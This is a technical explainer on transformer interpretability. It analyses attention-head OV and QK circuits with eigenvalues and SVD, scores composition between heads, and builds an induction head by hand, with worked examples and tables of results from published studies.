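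After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 were significantly copying by this measure. The diagonals were also strongly skewed towards positive values, and inspection of the expanded weights was consistent with the eigenvalues. The result is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of random weights. It is less clear how much of what each head does is copying, since the eigenvalues cannot show effects of one group of tokens on an unrelated one.

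The eigenvalues of W_OV alone describe what the head does to directions in the residual stream. Some heads with large negative eigenvalues attend mainly to the current token, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that these heads may delete information from the stream. Positive eigenvalues of a QK table are a sign that tokens attend to copies of themselves, which helps identify induction heads.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

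Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. The following table does this for two tokens in a large vocabulary, with zeros everywhere else:

M = [−1, 3], [−2, 4]

The trace is 3 and the determinant is (−1)(4) − (3)(−2) = 2, so the non-zero eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the score is 1, the maximum. But the first column is (−1, −2), so attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and the second token's by 2. Since the other logits do not change, both tokens become less likely.

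The large vocabulary matters here. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would be unaffected by the constant in each column, and the first token would gain probability because its logit falls by less than the other's. But column means are negligible when there are 50,000 tokens and almost all entries are zero.

The explanation lies in the eigenvectors, which are (3, 2) for eigenvalue 1 and (1, 1) for eigenvalue 2. They point in almost the same direction, with an angle of only 11 degrees between them. To write the first token as a combination of the two, we have to subtract one large vector from another:

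(1, 0) = (3, 2) − 2 · (1, 1)

M leaves the first vector unchanged and doubles the second, so the result is (3, 2) − 4 · (1, 1) = (−1, −2). Both eigenvectors raise themselves, but the token combines a positive amount of the first with a negative amount of the second, and only the negative part grows.

This cannot happen if the eigenvectors are orthogonal, as they are in a symmetric matrix. Each diagonal entry is then a sum of the eigenvalues, each multiplied by a square, so positive eigenvalues can't produce a negative entry. OV tables are generally not symmetric, so a high score shows that a head copies on average but gives little information about any particular token. The diagonal entries, which are −1 and 4 here, give that information.

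### Which tokens should count most

An unweighted average over the diagonal counts rare tokens as much as common ones. Suppose the 500 most common tokens make up 70% of a text and have diagonal entries of −1, while the other 49,500 have entries of 1. The unweighted average is 0.98, which suggests a strong copying head. Weighted by frequency, the average is −0.4, so attending to a typical token in the text makes that token less likely.

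The eigenvalue test can also account for token frequencies. If P is the diagonal matrix of these frequencies, we replace M with MP, whose trace is the sum of M's diagonal entries weighted by frequency. The calculation stays just as small, because MP has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E P W_U W_O.

Weighting tokens by frequency is not always better than weighting them equally. The bigram table can already predict "the" quite well, but a model can often predict an unusual name only by copying it from earlier in the text. The unweighted average may better reflect a head's role in copying such names, although it also includes tokens so rare that training has hardly changed their embeddings. Ideally, each token's weight would be the share of attention the head gives it in real text, but measuring this requires running the model. If the weighted and unweighted results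 differ a lot, it is best to report both.

### Separating what a head reads from what it writes

Suppose a head reads names of countries and raises the names of their capitals. If the two groups don't overlap, all its eigenvalues may be zero, even if its effect on the logits is large. The singular value decomposition (SVD) handles such cases because it uses separate vectors for input and output. It writes the table as

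M = σ₁ u₁ v₁^T + σ₂ u₂ v₂^T + …

with at most 64 terms for a 64-dimensional head. The vectors v_k are orthogonal to one another and have length 1, and so do the vectors u_k. Each v_k describes a pattern of source tokens that the head reads, u_k the pattern of logits it writes in response, and the singular value σ_k the strength of the effect. Keeping the largest terms gives the best approximation of that rank, measured by squared error. Papers that use row vectors reverse the roles, so in Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, the left singular vectors read and the right ones write.

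For the table [−1, 3], [−2, 4], the singular values are 5.46 and 0.37. The first term reads (−0.40, 0.91) and writes (0.58, 0.82), and by itself gives the table

[−1.27, 2.88], [−1.81, 4.09]

This accounts for 99.6% of the sum of squares. It also describes what the head does much better than the eigenvalues do, showing that attending to the second token raises both tokens and attending to the first lowers both.

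SVD suits the QK circuit because the rows and columns of that table have different roles. An eigenvector uses the same pattern for destinations and sources, so it is useful mainly for asking whether tokens attend to tokens like themselves. With singular vectors, the attention score of destination b for source a is

S[b, a] = Σ_k σ_k u_k[b] v_k[a]

A term might, for example, have large values of u for fragments such as "R" and large values of v for complete names such as " Ralph". The product is also positive if both values are negative, so each term describes two pairs of token groups for which it increases attention. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves the product unchanged, so the choice of which end of a direction to call positive is arbitrary. One should subtract each row's mean before the decomposition, because otherwise a leading term may consist largely of the constants that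 the attention softmax ignores.

It matters whether we decompose a token table or the smaller matrices W_OV and W_QK. Rotating the stream does not change the singular values of any of them. Stretching the stream, which a model without normalisation also allows, changes the singular values of W_OV and W_QK but not those of the token tables. Stretching also leaves the eigenvalues of W_OV unchanged.

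### How far the directions have a meaning

*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a forum tutorial, calls SVD the perfect tool for transformer matrices because they are very large and have low rank. Low rank guarantees a short list of terms, but each term may not correspond to something a person would recognise. SVD makes its directions orthogonal whether or not the model's own categories are. It also returns at most 64 directions, even if the head handles more categories.

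Directions with equal singular values are not unique. If a head copies every token in some group with the same strength, any set of orthogonal directions within the group is equally valid. When the values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can mix the vectors thoroughly. Directions with similar singular values are therefore best interpreted together, as a space, rather than named individually.

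In 2022, researchers tried this on GPT-2 medium by multiplying the singular vectors of each head's W_OV by the unembedding and listing the tokens with the largest entries. In the later layers, many lists had a clear theme. For example, one direction had words about fire at one end and ice at the other. The list for the top direction usually contained only very common or very rare words. The method worked much less well for QK circuits. Brown also found the top direction systematically less interpretable in VGG-16, an image classifier, where it tended to encode a texture that many classes share, like fur or hair.

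In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on a few singular directions. They decomposed the matrices of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, with the biases folded in, and gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

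| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from the full model | Accuracy, pruned / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. These are good results for so few directions, although the indirect-object model lost nine percentage points of accuracy. In the OV and MLP matrices, a "pruned" direction stayed in the model but received its input from an altered version of the prompt. The directions that were kept are the ones needed to distinguish the two versions, and the pruned ones may still do work that both prompts require.

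Ahmad and colleagues examined in detail the QK directions of head 6 in layer 9, which earlier research had identified as copying names. The top direction gave the first token of a text values 20 to 25 times larger than the others. The seventh separated names from verbs, averaging +3.52 for words such as "Mary" and −4.44 for words such as "gave". The twenty-eighth also responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. All the prompts came from the same few sentence patterns, so it is hard to tell whether the seventh direction distinguishes people from actions in general or relies on some other difference between the words in these sentences.

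The size of a singular value was a poor guide to importance, since the directions chosen by the trained masks preserved the predictions better than the same kind of selection by size. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives another reason to keep the small ones. It compares the singular values of weights in pretrained transformers, including BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1, with those expected from random matrix theory. The values departed from the theory at both ends of the range. The singular vectors there overlapped considerably with the main directions of the models' activations, which suggests that training had stored information in them.

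### Naming a direction from its top tokens

In the pronoun task, naming a direction after its top tokens can be misleading. The top OV direction in head 7 of layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07, and its leading tokens are "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". It couldn't help the model choose between feminine and masculine pronouns, because its average activation was 0.774 for prompts about women and 0.755 for prompts about men, and its trained mask was almost zero. A direction in head 9 of layer 10 has similar top tokens and separates the two kinds of prompt much better, with an average activation of 0.652 for women and −0.273 for men, although its singular value is only 9.15.

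The top tokens describe what a direction writes to the residual stream, but when it writes depends on the vector that reads from the stream. In a one-layer model, multiplying that vector by W_E gives a score for every source token, so both can be worked out from the weights. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the stream already contains the output of many earlier components, and Ahmad and colleagues had to run the model on prompts to measure the activations.

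They also replaced the activations of the gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%. The directions influence the pronoun, but the higher rates required amplification beyond the model's normal range.

A short list can also leave out most of a vector. If a vector of length 1 has 50,000 entries and the top five are all 0.02, those five account for 0.2% of its squared length. A coherent theme among them is very weak evidence about the other 99.8%. This percentage is easy to print next to each list.

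Gentile and colleagues looked for a more complete label in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They note that if a direction stands for "a red apple" but the candidate concepts include only "red" and "apple", picking the nearest match loses half the meaning. Their method describes the direction as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. It picks the best match, subtracts what that concept explains, and looks for another concept that fits the remainder, refitting all the weights each time. The method described one direction as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar terms.

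Unlike a list of top tokens, the remainder shows how much of the direction the label fails to explain. But the method favours concepts that resemble those already chosen, so a label's coherence is partly a product of the method. How well the label fits the direction has to be judged separately.

### Choosing a summary

The choice depends on the question:

| Question | Summary | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
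| Does this head copy a particular token? | That token's diagonal entry and its rank within the column | Centre the table first |
| Does it copy exact tokens in general? | Share of sampled tokens among their own top k | Allow for spelling variants |
| Does it copy on the whole, including broad groups? | Eigenvalue score | Check the diagonal for exceptions |
| What does it read, and what does it write in response? | Singular vectors of the OV table | Read both vectors of each pair |
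| Which destinations attend to which sources? | Singular vectors of the QK table | Remove row constants and consider both signs |
| What matters in ordinary text? | Any of these, weighted by frequency or measured attention | Compare with the unweighted result |

For a specific skip-trigram, it is better to skip the summaries and compute the relevant entries directly.

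## Measuring whether one head reads what another wrote

In a one-layer model, every head reads only the embedding, so no head can use another's output. Second-layer heads read the embedding plus everything the first layer added, so their QK and OV tables don't fully describe what they compute. A first-layer head with little direct effect on the logits may still matter because a later head uses its output.

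### The logits of a two-layer model

Write A1 and W_OV1 for the attention pattern and OV matrix of a first-layer head, and A2 and W_OV2 for those of a second-layer head. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the model computes

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ A2 ⊗ W_OV2) · (Id + Σ A1 ⊗ W_OV1) · (Id ⊗ W_E) · t

where each sum runs over the heads of its layer. Multiplying out gives

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t
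+ Σ (A1 ⊗ W_U W_OV1 W_E) t + Σ (A2 ⊗ W_U W_OV2 W_E) t
+ Σ Σ (A2 A1 ⊗ W_U W_OV2 W_OV1 W_E) t

The direct path and the single-head terms have the same form as in the one-layer model. The double sum is new and has one term for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. In each term, the first-layer head moves information to some position and the second-layer head moves it on from there. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 direct term, 24 single-head terms and 144 pair terms.

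This expansion treats the pattern A2 as fixed. But A2 also depends on what the first layer wrote, which Elhage and colleagues consider probably the most radical difference between one-layer and two-layer models.

### The attention scores of the second layer

Choose one first-layer head and split the stream at each position into that head's output w and everything else, y, so that x_i = y_i + w_i. The score that a second-layer head computes between destination i and source j then has four terms:

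x_i^T W_QK2 x_j = y_i^T W_QK2 y_j + y_i^T W_QK2 w_j + w_i^T W_QK2 y_j + w_i^T W_QK2 w_j

The first term does not involve the first-layer head. In the second term, that head's output enters through the keys, which is called K-composition. In the third it enters through the queries, which is called Q-composition, and in the last it enters through both. The output can also enter the later head's values, which is called V-composition and produces the pair terms in the logits.

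To see what K-composition adds, we can write it in tokens. The first-layer head's output at position j is W_OV1 Σ_k A1_jk W_E t_k. If we keep only the embedding part of y_i, the second term becomes

Σ_k A1_jk · t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E) t_k

The matrix in brackets is another vocabulary-by-vocabulary table. Its rows are destination tokens, and its columns are the tokens that the first-layer head attended to from position j. A second-layer head can therefore attend to position j because of a token at another position. If the first-layer head always attends to the previous position, the score depends on the token just before j, which is how K-composition produces induction heads. Q-composition does the same for the destination, so its query can depend on a token from earlier in the text.

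With 12 first-layer heads, each second-layer head has one table without composition, 12 with a first-layer head on the key side, 12 with one on the query side and 144 with one on each side. Wang gives a reason not to search the 144 separately. He proved that when the same first-layer head is on both sides, the size of that term's matrix, divided by the norms of its factors, cannot exceed the same ratio for the key term or the query term. In GPT-2 small, it was never more than 35% of the smaller of those two ratios. The bound covers only these relative sizes, because doubling the first-layer head's output doubles its key and query terms but quadruples the term with the head on both sides.

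### Virtual attention heads

The pair terms in the logits have the same form as single-head terms, with A2 A1 in place of the attention pattern and W_OV2 W_OV1 in place of the OV matrix. A2 A1 is itself a valid attention pattern. Each destination's row is an average of the rows of A1, weighted by that destination's row of A2, so its entries are never negative and sum to one.

For example, suppose the second-layer head at position 5 puts a weight of 0.7 on position 4 and 0.3 on position 2. The first-layer head at position 4 puts 0.9 on position 3 and 0.1 on position 1, and at position 2 it puts all its weight on position 1. The combined pattern at position 5 then has 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on position 3, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 on position 1.

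Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to another head, because they change A2. The first-layer head's output enters the scores before the softmax, so its effect depends on the scores of all the other sources. A product of the two heads' patterns and OV matrices can't express this dependence.

Virtual heads are numerous. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs with one head in an earlier layer than the other, and 380,160 chains of three. Virtual heads also suit small tasks. An ordinary head has a single attention pattern and typically 64 dimensions, which is a lot of capacity for detecting whether a text is in the first or third person. But a virtual head has no QK circuit of its own, so the attention patterns of its two component heads determine where it attends.

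An exercise in the Transformer Circuits Thread builds a virtual head by hand. The stream has 16 dimensions, numbered 0 to 15, and each head has four. Both heads attend to the previous position, one in each layer. The exercise has many solutions, and this is one:

| Head | Dimensions it reads at the previous position | Dimensions it writes at the present position |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
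| Second layer | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 12, 13, 14, 15 |

Suppose the text is "X Y Z" and the embedding of X has a 5 in dimension 0. The first-layer head, working at Y, copies the 5 into dimension 8 there. The second-layer head, working at Z, reads dimension 8 at Y and writes the 5 into dimension 15. Z now holds a number from two tokens back, although neither head ever attends that far. (The embeddings must leave dimension 8 empty, or Y's own value would get mixed in.)

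W_OV1 and W_OV2 each have four ones, including one in row 8, column 0 of W_OV1 and one in row 15, column 8 of W_OV2. Their product has a single one, in row 15, column 0. Of the two heads' eight dimensions, seven carry the previous token and one carries the token before it. This may explain why Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. However, ablation showed that virtual heads contributed little in their two-layer models.

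### The composition score

Multiplying out every pair's tables would take a long time, so it helps to know first which pairs are worth the trouble. Elhage and colleagues score a pair by the size of the product that links the two heads, divided by the sizes of its factors:

| Composition | Score |
|---|---|
| Keys | ‖W_QK2 W_OV1‖_F / (‖W_QK2‖_F ‖W_OV1‖_F) |
| Queries | ‖W_QK2^T W_OV1‖_F / (‖W_QK2‖_F ‖W_OV1‖_F) |
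| Values | ‖W_OV2 W_OV1‖_F / (‖W_OV2‖_F ‖W_OV1‖_F) |

The second row has a transpose because W_QK takes the query on its left and the key on its right. Without it, the formulas for queries and keys would give the same score.

The score C has a simple geometric meaning, which Wang worked out. The singular value decomposition splits the reading matrix into input directions and the writing matrix into output directions. Let p_k be the share of the reading matrix's squared norm that belongs to its kth input direction, q_l the same share for the lth output direction of the writing matrix, and θ_kl the angle between the two. Then

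C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

C² is thus a weighted average of squared cosines in which the strongest directions count most. Suppose each matrix has just two directions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and both matrices use the same plane of the stream. If the strong directions coincide, C² is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and C is 0.91. If the strong direction of each matrix coincides with the weak direction of the other, C² is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and C is 0.42.

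The formula also gives the score expected by chance. The squared cosines between a vector and the d axes of the stream add up to one, so a randomly oriented vector has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so if we rotate one head's directions at random, the expected C² is exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values are. A typical chance score is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. Elhage and colleagues corrected for chance by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

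High scores are hard to reach. A score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one, with the second reading the same direction the first writes. If two 64-dimensional heads have equal singular values and the second reads from exactly the space the first writes to, C² is 1/64, so C is only 0.125.

A working channel can score no better than chance. In the virtual head above, the product has a norm of 1 and each factor has a norm of 2, so the score is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25, the same as the chance level for 16 dimensions, √(1/16). In a 768-dimensional stream, two 64-dimensional heads that share exactly one direction and are otherwise orthogonal would score 0.016, less than half the chance level. A low score therefore rules out broad overlap between two heads, but not a narrow channel.

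### High scores with little or no effect

A high score doesn't show that the later head's behaviour depends on the earlier one. Suppose a first-layer head attends to the start token from every position, so it writes the same vector everywhere. A second-layer head may read that vector strongly through its keys, but the K-composition term is the same for every source position, so the softmax cancels it. The score would be the same if the first-layer head wrote a different vector at every position.

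The shared direction may also never occur when the model runs on real text. The score weights all inputs to the first-layer head equally, including directions that no token's embedding contains. For a first-layer head, we can correct this by multiplying W_OV1 on the right by W_E, so that only directions present in the embeddings count. In deeper models, the inputs also include the outputs of other components, which we can only find by running the model. Wang therefore describes his scores as a measure of potential connectivity rather than traffic.

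Dividing by the norms removes all information about strength from the composition score. Suppose ten sources have equal attention scores, so each gets a weight of 0.1, and K-composition raises one of the scores by 3, which raises its weight to 0.69. If we shrink W_OV1 to a hundredth of its size, the score rises by only 0.03 and the weight becomes 0.103, but the composition score stays the same.

The score also doesn't depend on the sign of the product. Replacing W_QK2 with its negative would leave the score unchanged, but the head would avoid the sources it used to prefer. To learn what information passes between the heads, we have to read or summarise the token table W_E^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E, as we would any other token table.

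### The error in the 2021 figure

Elhage and colleagues computed all three scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer model and drew the result as a wiring diagram. The only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention to the present token and the one two back, and those second-layer heads were induction heads. Most other heads seemed to take no part in composition, so they could be treated roughly as a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

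The figure was wrong. The team's library for low-rank matrices swapped factors inside a Frobenius norm, which is allowed only for traces and non-zero eigenvalues. For K-composition the correct quantity is

‖W_Q2^T W_K2 W_O1 W_V1‖_F

but the code computed one of these instead:

‖W_K2 W_O1 W_V1 W_Q2^T‖_F or ‖W_V1 W_Q2^T W_K2 W_O1‖_F

The team suspects that whoever wrote the code applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm. The query and value scores had the same fault.

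One-dimensional heads show the difference this makes. Let a, b and c be perpendicular directions of length 1. The first-layer head reads a and writes b. The second-layer head's key reads b, and its query reads a direction q. The correct product is q a^T, which has a norm of 1 whatever q is, because the key reads everything the first-layer head writes. The faulty formula gives |a · q|, which is 1 if the query also reads a and 0 if it reads c.

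The faulty score was therefore high only if the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote and its queries read from the same directions as the earlier head's values. An induction head meets both conditions, since it compares the current token with tokens that a previous-token head has moved. The code thus accidentally detected induction heads and filtered out most other composition.

In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall, mainly because two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The proposed mechanism for induction still holds, but the claim that it accounted for nearly all the composition in the model was wrong. The error did not affect any other figure in the paper.

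The trace formula for norms gives the correct score just as quickly. With X = W_K2 W_O1,

‖W_QK2 W_OV1‖_F² = trace(X^T (W_Q2 W_Q2^T) X (W_V1 W_V1^T))

Computing the full 768 by 768 product for a few pairs takes moments, and comparing its norm with the library's result would have exposed the error.

### Overlap without the singular values

The score of two whole heads can hide a narrow channel between them. One remedy is to split the heads into separate directions. In the virtual-head exercise, the one dimension that the first head writes and the second reads would score 1 on its own. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the singular value decomposition to split the heads of trained language models. They found that layers communicate through low-rank parts of the stream, and that the weights alone could predict interactions already known from experiments, including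 those between heads more than one layer apart. These channels have limited capacity, so the model has trouble copying the right item from the context when many items share one channel.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object to the weighting itself. Because strong directions dominate the composition score, two heads may score highly on account of a few directions while most of their spaces don't overlap. Their alternative ignores the singular values. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the space one head writes to, and those of U' a basis of the space another reads from, the projection kernel is

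PK = ‖U^T U'‖_F² = Σ cos² θ_i

where the θ_i are the principal angles between the two spaces. It ranges from 0 to the head dimension, and for spaces built from the same set of perpendicular axes it simply counts the axes they share. Two random 64-dimensional spaces in a 768-dimensional stream have an expected value of 64²/768, or 5.3.

The projection kernel uses only W_O from the earlier head and one of W_Q, W_K and W_V from the later one. Unlike the composition score, it therefore ignores whether the queries ever match a given key direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues also criticise the composition score for changing when one inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads. This criticism is fair, but it applies to the projection kernel too, because stretching the residual stream changes the angles between spaces.

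They compared the two measures on a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens and marked the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. For the keys, the projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and was relatively larger for many unrelated pairs.

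In GPT-2 small, the measures rank all pairs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop occurs because selecting pairs that are high on at least one measure weakens any correlation, but the two lists of top pairs clearly differ.

To decide which list is better, Yamagiwa and colleagues used 36 heads with known roles, mostly from earlier research on indirect object identification. They ranked all 9,504 pairs by each measure and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out these heads. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

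| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score of W_O with W_Q, W_K or W_V | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA, a general similarity measure | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity, another | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

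The projection kernel also had the best average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141 for the composition score) and in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). However, a measure can do well on this test by finding heads that matter in one well-studied task, even if the pairs it picks are not connected. Some connections that earlier experiments established are missing even from the 30 highest-scoring pairs of each type.

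Head 7 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small has high scores that are hard to interpret. It reads where many earlier heads write and writes where many later heads read, so it looks like a hub in the diagrams. But Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends almost entirely to its own position, so any information it may relay is already in the stream at that position, where later heads could read it directly.

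### A census of every pair

Wang kept the composition score and used it to compare all pairs of writing and reading components in a model, including the embedding, the unembedding and each MLP neuron. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B about 134 billion. He first folded the LayerNorm gains and centring into the weights. He also derived the exact variance of C² under random rotation, so he could report how many standard deviations each score is from chance.

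The table shows the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below:

| Model | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
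| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In randomly initialised models, only 2% to 3% of pairs fall above or below chance, so training produces the pattern. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of the key pairs in Pythia-160M were above chance and almost none were below. The share below chance grew later and reached 27% by the end of training. Most value pairs end up overlapping less than chance, which fits how rare V-composition was in the 2021 models. Wang does not establish why.

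These departures from chance are reliable but can be small. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang found that zero overlap would be 36 standard deviations below chance. Chance is a score of 0.036, so two standard deviations above it is about 0.037. The pair's actual result was 15.7 standard deviations above chance, which is a score of only about 0.043.

Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head pairs score significantly above chance, so a useful map needs a stricter criterion. Wang compared each pair with others of the same kind and the same distance in layers, and kept those that stood out at a false discovery rate of 5%. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidates (9,504 pairs with three scores each). Distant heads were linked more often than near ones, at a rate of 12.5% for pairs 11 layers apart and 6.4% for pairs in adjacent layers.

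An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups divided most of the heads into five communities. The five strongest induction heads, which Wang identified separately by their behaviour, all fell into one community of 30 heads. Head 11 of layer 4, a known previous-token head, had the highest K-composition score into each of these five. The map had recovered the connections behind induction without any information about what the heads do.

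Wang then tested whether the community matters for copying. He gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens, then the same 128 again. The model's loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a drop of 12.40 nats that can come only from copying. To disable a head, he replaced its attention-weighted values with their average over many texts. For each control, he disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

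| Heads disabled in GPT-2 small | Number | Share of the gain lost | Controls, median | Controls, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head, layer 4 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other heads of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

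The second row shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect. The previous-token head has the top score into every induction head, yet the model copies almost as well without it. Disabling only the 24 other heads also does limited damage, less than one of their random controls. But disabling them together with the previous-token head removes 72.9% of the gain, far more than the sum of the two separate losses. The most likely explanation is that several heads can supply what the induction heads need. A composition score can't reveal this because it measures only one pair of heads at a time.

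The same experiment gave less uniform results on the larger and newer models. The last two columns show the median losses for two kinds of control. One takes as many heads from each layer as the community has there, and the other takes heads from any layer, but only from outside the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Outside control |
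|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. The original result replicates cleanly in GPT-2 medium. It does not replicate cleanly in GPT-Neo, because disabling random heads also destroys most of that model's copying, and Wang reports the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. It fills more than half of many layers, so half of the layer-matched control consists of heads from the community itself. Finding that copying depends on so large a part of the model is little evidence of which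 connections are responsible for it.

MLP neurons also feed the induction heads, but their contribution is spread more widely. Disabling the 100 neurons in GPT-2 small with the highest combined scores into the five induction heads reduced the gain by 0.6%. Disabling the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of 1,000.

Wang also looked for directions that the whole model uses. He gave the matrices of every head, the embedding and the unembedding equal total weight, and found the ten directions with the highest combined score. From these he chose the two most closely tied to position rather than to token identity. For the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, he had to estimate the positional directions from activations. Deleting the two directions from the stream removed 82% to 96% of the copying gain in six models, while deleting two random directions removed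 at most 3%.

The deletion was much less selective in the three Pythia models than in GPT-2 small and large. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and 1.3 in GPT-2 large, but by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models could hardly predict anything after the deletion, and their failure to copy is not evidence that the two directions serve induction in particular. Deleting the top two principal components of the activations instead removed slightly more of the gain in GPT-2 medium and large, but also raised the loss on ordinary text more.

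## Building and recognising an induction head in the weights

If a text contains "A B" and the current token is A again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. It relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which writes each token's predecessor into the residual stream. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with these predecessors and attends to the position whose predecessor was A.

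The head attends to B because of the A before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that the identity of B has almost no effect on where the head attends and matters only for what the head does to the logits. The same weights therefore work for nearly any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. A copying head in a one-layer model, by contrast, depends on learned statistics about which tokens can plausibly follow which.

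### A worked example

Take the text "start A B C A", with positions numbered 0 to 4, where the model should predict B next. The vocabulary has four tokens. The stream has one block of four dimensions for the present token and another for the previous token, which is empty until the first layer fills it. The matrices below are written by rows, and each entry is a 4 by 4 block. The embedding writes to the first block, and the unembedding reads from it:

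W_E = [Id], [0]

W_U = [Id, 0]

The first head attends by position. As in the 2021 models, position vectors join the stream only for queries and keys. Here they have five coordinates of their own, and position i has a 1 in coordinate i. In these coordinates, W_QK1 has a 10 in row i, column i − 1, for every i above 0, and zeros elsewhere. Each position after the first then puts more than 0.999 of its attention on the position before it. The head copies the source's first block into the destination's second block:

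W_OV1 = [0, 0], [Id, 0]

The second head compares the destination's present token with the source's previous token. It gives a score of 5 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It then copies the source's present token, with a strength of 5:

W_QK2 = [0, 5 Id], [0, 0]

W_OV2 = [5 Id, 0], [0, 0]

At the final A, the second head computes the following:

| Position | Present-token block | Previous-token block | Score | Attention |
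|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention weight on B is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4 = 0.974. The head adds 5 × 0.974 = 4.87 to the logit of B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.96. Most of the remaining probability goes to A, because the direct path in this small model makes every token predict itself. In a trained model, the direct path would hold bigram statistics instead.

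A longer text needs a higher match score. With one match among 2,048 positions, a score of 5 would put only 0.07 of the attention on B. Raising that back to 0.974 takes a score of about 11.2. The required score grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so even very long texts don't need extreme weights.

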